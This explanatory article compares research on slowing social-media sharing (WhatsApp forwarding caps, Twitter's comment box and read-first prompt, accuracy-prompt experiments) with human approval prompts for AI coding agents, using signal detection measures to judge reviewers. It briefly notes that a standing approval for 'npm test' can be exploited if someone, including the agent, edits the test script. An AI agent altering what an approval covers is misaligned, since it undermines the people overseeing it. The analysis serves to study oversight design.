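# What experiments on slowing down social media sharing imply for AI agent approval prompts

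## What are approval prompts and sharing friction, and what counts as success?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers commonly add approval prompts, which are requests that a person allow or deny a specific action before the agent takes it. People approve most of these requests, and it is unclear how much protection the prompts provide.

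Social media companies faced a related problem earlier. Forwarding a message takes a couple of taps whether the message is true or false, and since at least 2018 platforms and researchers have tested ways to slow people down before they share, usually called friction. Approval prompts and sharing limits both put a small obstacle before an action. But the person forwarding a message came up with the idea, while the person at an approval prompt is judging the agent's proposal.

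### A message and a command

Suppose a woman reads in her family's WhatsApp group that the tap water in her city is unsafe, and wants to forward the message. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test of lower limits on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, and in January 2019 the company set the limit at five for everybody. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times, which carry a double-arrow label. If the water warning has this label, the woman can still send it to everyone she knows, but she has to forward it to each chat separately. The limit applies whether or not the warning is true, because WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end and so does not read them.

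Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent changes some files, then tries to run a command to check its work, and a box appears on the screen. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the box shows the command `npm test`, a short description of its purpose (running the project's tests), and a note that the command needs the programmer's approval. The programmer can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that start this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

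The language model cannot run the command itself. It writes a request that names a tool and gives the text of the command, and the program around the model checks that request against the programmer's saved rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run. If no rule matches and the command is not on a built-in list of harmless read-only commands, the program shows the prompt and waits. Telling the model to be careful affects which commands it tries to run, but does not change which ones the program allows.

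"Yes" runs this one command, and the model gets the result and carries on. "No" blocks the command. It also ends the agent's turn, unless the programmer types a reason, which the model receives before it continues. Denying a command can therefore halt the task or just make it take longer.

"Don't ask again" mostly approves commands the programmer has not seen yet. If the programmer chooses it for `npm test`, the program saves a rule allowing any command that begins with those words, and the rule applies in every later session on the same project. The approved command can later do something different, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings list as its tests, and someone, including the agent, could edit that script.

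The remaining answer, auto mode, has a second model do the reviewing. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode by default, and programmers must pick Manual mode if they want the agent to ask before most edits, commands and network connections. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also asks selectively. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, a technical limit on what the agent can access, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. In the standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

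### Four kinds of friction

Friction is anything a designer adds that makes an action take more time or effort without forbidding it. Tomalin (2023), in *Rethinking online friction in the information society*, sorted online friction into types that include impeding and distracting friction. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) adopts this distinction. Impeding friction holds up the action until the user has done something, such as pass a short quiz. Distracting friction draws the user's attention but leaves every option open.

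For comparing sharing with approvals, a sorting into four kinds is more useful.

A *cap* limits how much a person can do at once. WhatsApp's five-chat limit on forwarding is a cap, and so is its one-chat limit for messages marked with double arrows. A cap is friction rather than a ban because the user can repeat the action. For an agent, a cap might limit how many emails it can send before someone has to approve the next batch.

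An *extra step* is one more thing the person must do before the action goes through. For example, Jahn and colleagues recount that Twitter once tried replacing its one-tap retweet with a version that asked users to add their own comment.

A *general reminder* draws a person's attention to a factor they should consider, without giving any information about the specific item they are deciding about. The best-known type in research on sharing is the accuracy prompt, a message or question that gets people to think about whether content is true before they share it. For example, a researcher might ask someone to rate the accuracy of one headline and then show them a news feed unrelated to it.

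A *warning about a specific item* gives the reader information about that item. A fact-checker's label on a post is the clearest example. WhatsApp's double arrows are a weaker example, because they show that a message has been forwarded many times but not that it is false.

An approval prompt usually combines more than one of these. It is always an extra step, because the command waits for a keystroke, but whether it is anything more depends on what the box contains. The `npm test` example has a description and a command but no warning, so the programmer has to work out alone whether there is a problem. If the box also included a warning that the test script had changed since yesterday, the prompt would be both an extra step and a specific warning.

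### Four outcomes

Suppose an agent asks a person to approve an action, and somebody has determined, independently of the person's answer, whether the action is harmful, much as fact-checkers determine whether a headline is false. There are then four possible outcomes, because the person can approve or reject the action, and the action can be harmful or harmless.

| | Person denies | Person allows |
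|---|---|---|
| Action is harmful | catch | miss |
| Action is harmless | wrongful denial | correct approval |

The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denies, and the *wrongful denial rate* is the share of harmless actions denied. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when harmful actions are rare.

In an invented example, an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Under the old prompt, a reviewer denies a tenth of all actions more or less at random, which blocks 1 harmful action and 99 harmless ones. The company then introduces a prompt with red text and a five-second delay. The reviewer finds it so tiresome that they deny half of all actions, again more or less at random, which blocks 5 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones. The number of harmful actions that go through falls from 9 to 5, a 44 percent reduction. But the reviewer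 is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and tossing a coin would give about the same result.

The new prompt stopped four more harmful actions but caused 396 more wrongful denials, or 99 for each harmful action stopped. If a harmful action is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful denial, a reviewer who can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones should deny everything, and a ban would do that without taking up anyone's time. If it is less bad than that, the reviewer should allow everything, so the prompt adds nothing in either case.

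Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions without looking is right 990 times. A much more useful reviewer, who catches 5 of the 10 harmful actions but wrongly denies 99 harmless ones, is right only 896 times.

Misinformation researchers have faced the same problem. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) note that a study using only false headlines cannot distinguish better judgment from suspicion of everything. Since most of the news people come across is true, general suspicion can do more harm than good. They recommend showing people both true and false items and measuring *discernment*, the average response to true items minus the average response to false ones. For sharing, this is the rate at which people share true items minus the rate at which they share false ones. For approvals,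 it is the rate at which people allow harmless actions minus the rate at which they allow harmful ones, which equals the catch rate minus the wrongful denial rate. A reviewer who denies half of all actions, whether harmful or harmless, has a discernment of zero, while one who catches half of the harmful actions and denies a tenth of the harmless ones scores 40 percentage points.

Guay and colleagues add two cautions that also apply to approval prompts. First, researchers should also report the effects on true and false items separately, because very different changes in the two can produce the same difference between them. Second, a plain subtraction treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, so anyone who thinks otherwise should choose the weights before running the experiment. Equal weights would make little sense for an agent that can delete a customer database.

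### Judgement and strictness

Discernment also has a weakness, which is easiest to see using signal detection theory. Psychologists first used the theory to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who look for errors in AI systems' output, and it fits approval prompts fairly well.

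The idea is that each proposed action leaves the reviewer with an impression of how dangerous it looks. Harmful actions look more dangerous on average, but the two groups overlap. A command that deletes a folder of temporary files looks alarming and may be harmless, while a routine installation may bring in malicious code. The reviewer has a threshold somewhere on this scale, and denies whatever looks more dangerous than that. Two things can therefore change: how far apart the groups are in the reviewer's eyes, and where the threshold sits. The theory has a measure for each:

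d' = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful denial rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(wrongful denial rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 10 percent becomes −1.28 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. The measure d' (read "d-prime") is how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones, and it is 0 for someone who is guessing. The measure c is positive if the reviewer tends to allow actions and negative if they tend to deny them. When c is 0, the reviewer misses harmful actions at the same rate as they wrongly deny harmless ones.

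The sign of c often causes confusion. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, uses the same formulas but counts calling real news real as a hit, so a positive c means the reader is sceptical. With approvals, the target is the harmful action, so a positive c means the reviewer is lenient.

For the reviewers in the example the numbers come out like this:

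| Reviewer | Harmful actions denied (of 10) | Harmless actions denied (of 990) | Discernment | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies a tenth of everything | 1 | 99 | 0 points | 0 | 1.28 |
| Denies half of everything | 5 | 495 | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Denies half of the harmful, a tenth of the harmless | 5 | 99 | 40 points | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The tiresome new prompt moved c from 1.28 to 0 and left d' at zero. The reviewer became stricter but no better at telling bad requests from good ones.

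The last reviewer in the table also shows a flaw in simple discernment, which can change even when a reviewer's ability does not. Suppose this person still has a d' of 1.28 but is in a hurry and denies only 1 percent of harmless actions. The catch rate drops to about 15 percent and discernment to 14 points. If the same person becomes strict enough to bring c down to 0, the catch rate is 74 percent, the wrongful denial rate is 26 percent, and discernment is 48 points, more than three times as high. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, make this objection to the misinformation literature, where people often rate headlines on a seven-point scale. They prefer a measure built from the whole range of ratings. An approval prompt collects only an allow or a deny, so d' and c are usually the best measures available.

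The plain rates are still needed alongside d' and c. In its usual form, d' assumes that impressions of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, which nobody can check from allow-or-deny answers alone. The company that runs the agent also bears the consequences of actual deletions and delays, which depend on the user's threshold for allowing an action as much as on the user's ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Anyone who has the two rates can calculate discernment, d' and c from them.

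Rare harm also makes a reviewer's performance hard to measure. With only ten harmful actions, one more catch raises the catch rate by ten percentage points, and a reviewer who catches all ten has an infinite d'. Batailler and colleagues describe a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. For ten harmful actions, the corrected catch rate is 0.95, and a reviewer who catches them all while denying a tenth of the harmless ones gets a d' of 2.93. With a hundred harmful actions, a reviewer with the same rates would get 3.86.

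## Do forwarding limits and extra steps reduce bad sharing, or all sharing?

Measuring discernment requires knowing which shared items were false. WhatsApp cannot tell which of its users' messages are false, and Twitter did not report how many false items were shared when it changed its retweet button in 2020. Both companies instead reported how much overall sharing fell. Outside researchers have since studied which kinds of content were shared less, in more detail for Twitter than for WhatsApp.

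### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp first limited forwarding in July 2018. The journalism institute Poynter (2018) reported that rumours had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths in mob violence in India since May of that year. Users could forward a message to at most 20 chats at a time, or five in India, where WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. In January 2019, WhatsApp extended the limit of five worldwide. It later said that its limits had cut total forwards by 25 percent.

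In April 2020, WhatsApp limited the forwarding of "highly forwarded" messages, which people had already passed along at least five times. About two weeks later, the company said people were sending 70 percent fewer of these messages worldwide, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). In May 2022, WhatsApp added another limit, under which a message that someone has forwarded even once can go to only one group at a time.

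The 70 percent figure compares two points in time, and forwarding on WhatsApp had just increased significantly at the start of the pandemic. Some of the fall may have come from that increase subsiding, but the limit probably caused most of a drop this large within two weeks.

Neither figure shows whether the limits reduced the sharing of false messages, because encryption keeps WhatsApp from reading what people send. Each message carries a count of how often people have forwarded it, which lets the company enforce the limits and total the forwards, but not separate true messages from false ones. If people forwarded 70 percent fewer rumours and 70 percent fewer recipes, WhatsApp's statistics would look the same as if the drop had been mostly in rumours.

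Messages donated by WhatsApp users give a rough idea of what the limits affect. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,391 messages labeled "forwarded many times" from volunteers in three countries. Misinformation made up over 25 percent of them in India, 30 percent in Indonesia and 10 percent in Colombia. The samples were small and unusual (the Indian one came from 31 men in a single village), but a larger Indian study also found that misinformation was a minority of highly forwarded content. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025), a professional fact-checker labeled about 2,000 highly forwarded items, classing 401 as misinformation, 116 as propaganda, 111 as hate speech and 1,149 as ordinary content, such as greetings, religious messages, entertainment and local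 news.

Suppose the 2020 limit removed 70 percent of highly forwarded messages, at the same rate for false messages as for others, in a place where a quarter of them were false. Out of every 1,000, it would have stopped 175 false messages and 525 others, and a quarter of the remaining 300 would still be false. If only 10 percent were false, the Colombian rate, it would have stopped nine other messages for each false one. The reviewer who denies more requests of every kind produces the same pattern.

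However, sharing may have fallen more for harmful or false messages than for others. A forwarding limit matters most for messages that are forwarded many times, and Liu and colleagues found that harmful messages reached greater depth (longer chains of groups) and breadth (more groups at each step) than ordinary ones. If false messages depend more on repeated forwarding, a limit should reduce their spread more. Jahn and colleagues also cite a theoretical model by Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2022) in which messages change as people pass them on, so that shorter or narrower chains improve the ratio of true to false messages. But Liu and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024, when all the limits were already in place, so they could not compare how messages spread with and without them. They also had to infer the routes from the times at which messages appeared in different groups.

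WhatsApp accepts that its forwarding limits also affect harmless messages. In 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked it to add a "pause and reflect" step to forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, partly because more friction would have "an even greater impact on benign messages". It also argued that researchers who study the limits and the double-arrow label separately miss how the two work together. That may be right, but WhatsApp has not published data that would let anyone check.

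### Delay and evasion

A forwarding limit could give people time to correct a rumour before most of a community has seen it, even if the limit treats true and false messages alike. Melo, Vieira and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much delay the limits provide in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They collected data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked two groups whenever they shared a member. The Indian network was the largest, with 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users.

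The simulation models the message as spreading like an epidemic. One randomly chosen user starts with the message. In each round, people who are spreading it may send it to some of their groups, up to the limit, and everyone in those groups sees it. Anyone who has seen it may become a spreader too. In the main runs, the probabilities of sending the message and of becoming a spreader were both 10 percent. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups, the last being the number of contacts WhatsApp allowed on a broadcast list.

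Lower limits slowed the message by about a factor of ten, but it still took over the network within about 60 rounds, whatever the limit. This is partly due to the design, because the spreaders in this version never lose interest. The message must eventually reach everyone who is connected, and a limit can only change how long that takes.

Real messages often die out quickly. Among images that appeared at least twice in the data, 80 percent were gone within two days. A delay could mean that many people never see such a short-lived message. Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which the message expires. When it lasted 100 rounds, it still reached more than half of the users. But they ran this version only with the limit of five, so it is unclear how many more people the message would have reached under a looser limit.

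The simulation does not account for whether a message is true, so the limit would delay the family's warning about tap water just as much if it were correct.

People can also get around the limits. Poynter reported in 2018 that fact-checkers in Brazil saw users save images and videos to their phones and send them as new messages, which removes the "forwarded" label. WhatsApp presumably doesn't count these messages as forwards, so its figures would overstate the drop in how much of this material people received.

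Poynter (2019) described a wave of hoaxes that spread after the forwarding limit of five was in force. Brazil's education minister had justified budget cuts by claiming there were naked people and debauchery on university campuses. Within 24 hours, circulation of old and out-of-context images of nude students on WhatsApp rose by 950 percent.

### Twitter's comment box

In October 2020, a few weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter began opening a comment box whenever someone tapped the retweet button. Users who wrote a comment posted a quote tweet, which shows the original tweet below the comment. They could still post an ordinary retweet by leaving the box empty, so sharing without comment took just one more tap than before.

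Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 percent and quote tweets rose by 26 percent, and that the two combined fell by 20 percent. Quote tweets were much rarer to begin with, so their rise made up for little of the loss. The three percentages imply about one additional quote tweet for every 14 retweets that disappeared. Twitter had hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but 45 percent of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. It brought back the old button on 16 December 2020.

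The company said the change had slowed misleading information "by virtue of an overall reduction in the amount of sharing". That could be true even if the box did not improve anyone's judgement.

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) tested whether the box affected some news more than other news. They compared retweets of over 160,000 tweets by US news outlets before and after the change, using outside organisations' ratings of how factual each outlet was and whether it leaned left or right. If the box made people think about accuracy, retweets of unreliable outlets should have fallen the most.

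Retweets of news outlets fell by more than 15 percent on average, but retweets of unreliable outlets fell no more than those of reliable ones, and may have fallen less. The study used reliability ratings for outlets, not individual stories, so it could have missed a shift from false stories to true ones within the same outlet. The result is still evidence against the idea that a pause by itself leads people to choose better sources.

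An outlet's politics made much more difference. Retweets fell by about 20 percent for left-wing outlets but only 5 percent for right-wing ones. Ershov and Morales considered several explanations, including bots, the tone of the tweets and outlets' criticism of big technology companies, and concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Data on individual users who shared news supported this conclusion.

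After Twitter changed its share button, tweets from college football teams in mostly Republican counties also lost less sharing than tweets from teams in mostly Democratic ones. The button changed for everyone at once, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group, and the election might have changed how eagerly the left and the right shared political news. The football result is useful evidence because the election is less likely to have changed how they shared football.

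When sharing takes an extra step, the people who care least about sharing a post seem to drop out first, while those who are keen, or who resent being nudged, carry on. If people are especially keen to share a false story, the step could even remove more true stories than false ones.

Before the same election, Facebook instead changed its news feed algorithm to make some content less visible. In the 2021 working-paper version of their study, Ershov and Morales found that sharing on Facebook fell more for the less factual outlets, but on Twitter it fell more for the more factual ones. Twitter's box opened for every retweet, whereas a ranking algorithm can treat sources differently.

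### Did the comment box make people think?

*The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) followed 82,617 US users from August 2020 to January 2021 and compared the comments each person wrote in quote tweets before, during and after the change. The researchers used software to rate whether each comment gave evidence for its claims, engaged with the other person and showed respect. They also measured the length of the comments and the time between the original tweet and the quote.

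The comments got slightly worse. They gave evidence less often and showed less engagement and respect, and their average length fell from 71 to 67 characters. Only response time changed in the direction Twitter wanted, rising slightly. People who had often written quote tweets before the change did better than others on several measures, including evidence, respect and length.

These results do not establish that the box made people think less. Many of the new quote tweets came from people who previously would have retweeted without comment, and their perfunctory remarks lower the average even if nobody's thinking got worse. Response time averaged about eight days, so it mostly depends on when people came across a tweet, not how long they considered it. Anyone who opened the box, thought again and decided not to share left no comment to rate. Zhang and colleagues do show that making people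 pass through a comment box does not get most of them to write thoughtful comments.

### Friction with and without learning

Jahn and colleagues used a simulation to study what would have to happen during a pause for it to improve what people share. Each of the 1,000 simulated users sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. On each turn, a user either writes a new post or re-shares one from the feed, with equal probability. Every post has two unrelated scores, one for quality and one for how engaging it is. Users normally choose what to re-share based on the second score.

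Two settings control the friction. The first, *f*, is the probability that friction stops a re-share, because the user reconsiders or fails a quiz. The second, *ℓ*, is the probability that a user who has met friction before chooses what to share by quality instead.

When users learned nothing, friction reduced the number of posts but left their average quality unchanged. When friction stopped one re-share in ten, average quality rose by more than a third if users always applied what they had learned, and by less if they applied it half the time. Stopping a larger share of re-shares brought no further gain, and high levels of friction reduced average quality because users who had learned to pick better posts could not share them.

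The first of these results is close to an assumption, because friction in the model stops re-shares at random and so cannot raise average quality. The benefit of learning is also partly built in, since the model defines learning as choosing by quality. A single encounter with friction teaches a user permanently, which is one reason a small amount works so well. If the lesson wore off, users would need more frequent reminders, and the best amount of friction might be higher.

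The simulation still helps interpret Twitter's results. A comment box gives users no information about quality and doesn't teach them how to judge it, so it resembles the version without learning. The lack of any improvement in the reliability of the outlets people shared fits that. Experiments are needed to show whether real prompts can teach people something they go on to use. *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) calls its simulations preliminary and proposes a field experiment on friction that teaches users a platform's community standards.

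### What a cap does without anyone's attention

A comment box can improve sharing only if the person stops to think, and someone who isn't thinking can get past it with one more tap. A cap limits sharing whether or not anyone is paying attention. A woman who forwards the tap-water warning without reading it can still send it to only one chat at a time, and the same limit applies to someone who knows it is false and wants to spread it. Similarly, a cap on the number of emails an AI agent can send would hold even if its supervisor had stopped reading the approval prompts.

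With a forwarding cap, effort also grows with the number of people the sender wants to reach. Forwarding a message to 100 chats takes 20 rounds under a limit of five and 100 rounds under a limit of one. Twitter's box, by contrast, added one tap whether the person had 50 followers or five million.

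## Do prompts to read first or to think about accuracy improve what people share?

In June 2020, four months before the comment box, Twitter began testing another prompt on the retweet button, mostly on Android phones. A company spokesperson told Consumer Reports that it appeared when someone was about to retweet an article without having clicked on the link. It displayed a reminder that headlines don't tell the full story and an option to open the article. Unlike the comment box, which later opened for every retweet, this prompt appeared only when Twitter had some sign that the person had not read the article.

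Twitter announced the results on 24 September 2020, in a tweet that Neowin (2020) reproduced. People opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt. Opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33 percent, and some people decided not to retweet after opening the article. The press treated the prompt as a success, as in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*.

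Both percentages are relative increases, and Twitter's announcement did not include the starting rates. If 10 in every 100 people opened an article before retweeting it, a 33 percent increase would bring that to about 13, and the other 87 would still retweet it without opening it.

Opening an article is also different from reading it. Masters of Media's *Call to think* (2020) pointed out that Twitter could not tell whether someone had read the article in another browser, or had opened it after the prompt and closed it at once. Reading an article doesn't always lead to a better decision about sharing it, either. The Consumer Reports journalist who described the prompt had tapped retweet on an article about a poll on COVID-19 deaths, felt shamed into reading it, and then retweeted it. The prompt worked as Twitter intended, but it delayed the retweet by only a few minutes. Someone who opens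 a false article may find it convincing and share it more enthusiastically.

Twitter did not report whether its prompt to read first made people drop more false articles than true ones, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it improved what people shared. Researchers have much better evidence on accuracy prompts.

### The inattention account

People might share a false headline for at least three reasons. They may believe it. They may know or suspect it is false and share it anyway, because it is funny or makes the other political party look bad. Or they may not think about whether it is true, although they would have doubted it if asked.

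The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, with several colleagues, have argued that the third reason accounts for a good deal of the sharing of false news. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that people could often tell true headlines from false ones when judging accuracy, but whether a headline was true had little effect on whether they intended to share it. They argue that most people would rather share accurate news, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as how their friends will react.

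An accuracy prompt can test the account because it contains no information about the headlines people see next. It cannot help someone who believes a false headline, and it should make no difference to someone who doesn't care about accuracy. If it reduces the sharing of false headlines but not true ones, at least some people must have been failing to use what they already knew. The test is imperfect because the prompt may also suggest to participants that the researchers want them to be careful.

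Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, asked one group of Americans to judge the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19. They then showed that group and a control group 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic and asked how likely people would be to share each one. In the control group, intentions to share were only 0.05 standard deviations higher for true headlines than for false ones, a gap that could have been chance. The gap was 0.14 in the group that had judged a headline first.

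The researchers correctly described this as nearly tripling discernment, but discernment started close to zero. The question widened the gap between true and false headlines by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely to share) to 1 (extremely likely).

### Explaining each headline

A more demanding intervention is to make people justify their view of every headline. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false can help*, showed 24 political headlines, half of them true, to 501 Americans recruited online. The control group rated how likely they would be to share each headline, from 1 to 6. Before rating each headline, the other participants had to respond to the prompt "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false."

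The average rating for false headlines was 2.11 in the control group and 1.79 among those who wrote explanations. For true headlines, the averages were 2.17 and 2.20, which is no real difference. If typing had simply put people off, ratings for true headlines should have fallen too. Twitter's comment box, by contrast, reduced retweets of reliable outlets at least as much as those of unreliable ones.

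Fazio suggests that explaining might work by leading people to check a headline against what they know, slowing them down, or making them feel that accuracy is expected of them. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which mattered or whether the delay contributed at all.

Participants had seen half of the headlines earlier in the experiment, when they rated how interested they were in reading each story. Explaining lowered the average rating by 0.42 points for new false headlines and by 0.22 for repeated ones. Other research has found that repetition makes false claims seem truer, so participants may have had fewer doubts to draw on when explaining the familiar headlines.

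The false headlines came from sites such as dailyheadlines.net and the true ones from outlets such as the *New York Times*. The source appeared below the headline, so people asked to explain how they knew a story was false often had a clue on the screen. Fazio acknowledges that the results may differ when it is less obvious which stories to suspect.

### Twenty experiments and a weaker replication

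A brief reminder about accuracy is much easier to use widely on social media than asking people for a written explanation before every share. Pennycook and Rand's group has tested many versions of this reminder, and in 2022 it pooled all 20 of its experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. The reminders reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10 percent and had no clear effect on intentions to share true ones.

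*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the same result as a 72 percent increase in discernment. Both percentages follow from the average ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, people without a prompt rated false headlines 0.341 and true ones 0.396, a gap of 0.055. With a prompt, the averages were 0.309 and 0.404, a gap of 0.095. The gap grew by almost three quarters because it was small to begin with. Even with a prompt, people were nearly as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

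The group included every relevant experiment it had run, whatever the result, so unpublished failures do not bias the average. But the people who proposed the inattention account also designed all 20 experiments.

For 15 of the pooled experiments, other participants rated how accurate each headline seemed. Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible, with a correlation of 0.77 between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on sharing it. This also supports the account that a reminder leads people to act on doubts they already have. If so, a reminder does little to stop people from sharing a falsehood that looks true. Similarly, a programmer who cannot see anything wrong with a command will probably still allow it after a reminder to be careful.

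*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the COVID-19 experiment with newer headlines, as part of a large project to repeat published studies. The first 701 participants showed no effect. The researchers then collected more data, as the project's rules required, and across all 1,583 participants the accuracy question increased discernment about half as much as in the original experiment. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not correct for testing the data twice, and in one analysis the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the question had an effect as if it had none.

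| | Scale | False headlines, without → with prompt | True headlines, without → with prompt | Gap, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazio, explaining each headline | 1 to 6 | 2.11 → 1.79 | 2.17 → 2.20 | 0.06 → 0.41 |
| Twenty pooled experiments | 0 to 1 | 0.341 → 0.309 | 0.396 → 0.404 | 0.055 → 0.095 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, one accuracy question | 1 to 6 | 3.04 → 2.89 | 3.23 → 3.15 | 0.19 → 0.26 |

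On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap widened by 0.07 in Fazio's experiment, 0.04 in the pooled experiments and 0.015 in the replication. Explaining every headline seems to do more than a passing reminder, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different headlines and participants.

The separate columns for true and false headlines matter here, as Guay and colleagues argued they would, because the pattern of results differed between the two experiments. In the original COVID-19 experiment, discernment improved because people became more willing to share true headlines, while sharing of false ones did not fall. In the replication, people became less willing to share both kinds, though the fall for true headlines could have been due to chance.

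Researchers also disagree about how long the effect lasts. The pooled experiments showed no clear decline over the 20 to 30 headlines in a session. But *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, reports that in the replication the effect seemed to wear off after several headlines. It describes the overall effect as small and the replication results as mixed.

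### Do accuracy prompts work on both sides of politics?

Some researchers argue that accuracy prompts fail with conservatives, which would be a serious limitation in the United States. If people share false stories to help their side, reminding them about accuracy should have little effect.

*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports a joint analysis by two teams that had disagreed about this. It covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Researchers could reasonably make different choices in such an analysis, such as how to define a Republican or whether to exclude inattentive participants, so the teams ran 70 versions. Accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in every version.

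Half of the tests for a difference between Democrats and Republicans found one. Asking people to judge a single headline worked better on Democrats. One team had named this comparison in advance as a critical test of its position, but the difference did not appear consistently under other definitions or with other types of prompt. Researchers now disagree mostly about how much smaller the effect on Republicans is, if it is smaller at all. That is a better result than Twitter's comment box had with conservative users, who seem to have largely ignored it.

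People's beliefs may matter more than their party, because a reminder can't bring out doubts they don't have. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* describes an experiment with over 34,000 people, who each saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. A prompt reduced intentions to share the false ones by 9.4 percent overall, close to the figure from the pooled experiments. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, it did not improve sharing in countries where people were more inclined to believe misinformation.

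Interventions other than drawing attention to accuracy also work in surveys. *Combating misinformation* (Fazio and colleagues, 2024) compared nine interventions in one experiment with 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. The interventions relied on different psychological mechanisms, and a wide variety of them improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. So if discernment improves after an intervention, that is not by itself evidence for the inattention account, which the link with perceived accuracy supports more strongly.

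### The Facebook trial

In all of these experiments, people knew they were taking part in research and said what they would share. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured what people actually shared. A team at Meta ran one trial on Facebook and an academic team ran several on Twitter, both using advertisements to deliver the prompts.

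The Facebook trial ran for three weeks in January and February 2023 and included about 33 million users in the United States. For half of them, Facebook replaced an average of 3.2 ads with accuracy prompts. One group saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, and a second saw a nine-second video encouraging them to check for accuracy. A third saw a randomly chosen prompt, such as a message that 88 percent of Americans think it important that the news they read online is accurate. The control group saw ordinary ads in the same slots.

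Meta's researchers looked at what people posted in the hour after their first prompt. Among those who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the prompt reduced the proportion who posted any by 2.6 percent. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or an automated classifier had flagged it.

This figure is relative. Without the prompt, about 2.2 percent of these people would have shared misinformation during the hour, so the prompt stopped about six people in every 10,000 from doing so. It had no detectable effect on the other 93.5 percent of users in the trial, since hardly any of them were going to share misinformation anyway.

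The prompt did not clearly reduce the sharing of other posts. Among the recent sharers, the number of misinformation posts fell by about 3 percent and other posts by 0.6 percent, a difference that chance would not easily explain. So the small effect seems to have come from better discernment rather than a general reluctance to post.

Over the full three weeks, the trial detected no effect, even among recent sharers. If a prompt works only until something else draws a person's attention, three prompts in three weeks leave most of their time on Facebook unaffected.

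### The Twitter trials

Lin and colleagues ran four Twitter trials between October 2021 and April 2022 to test whether more frequent reminders would have a lasting effect. The trials showed people an average of about three ads a day for at least eight days. The researchers used 50 different videos so that people would not get used to the prompts and ignore them, and found no sign that the effect weakened during the campaigns.

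Three of the trials involved a total of 75,763 very active users who had recently shared questionable material: links to low-quality news sites, tweets about the "deep state", or hashtags from the truckers' protest in Ottawa. The researchers counted retweets with links to sites that experts had rated as low quality or, for the Ottawa protest, retweets with its hashtags. People assigned to see the ads made 3.7 percent fewer of these retweets than the control group.

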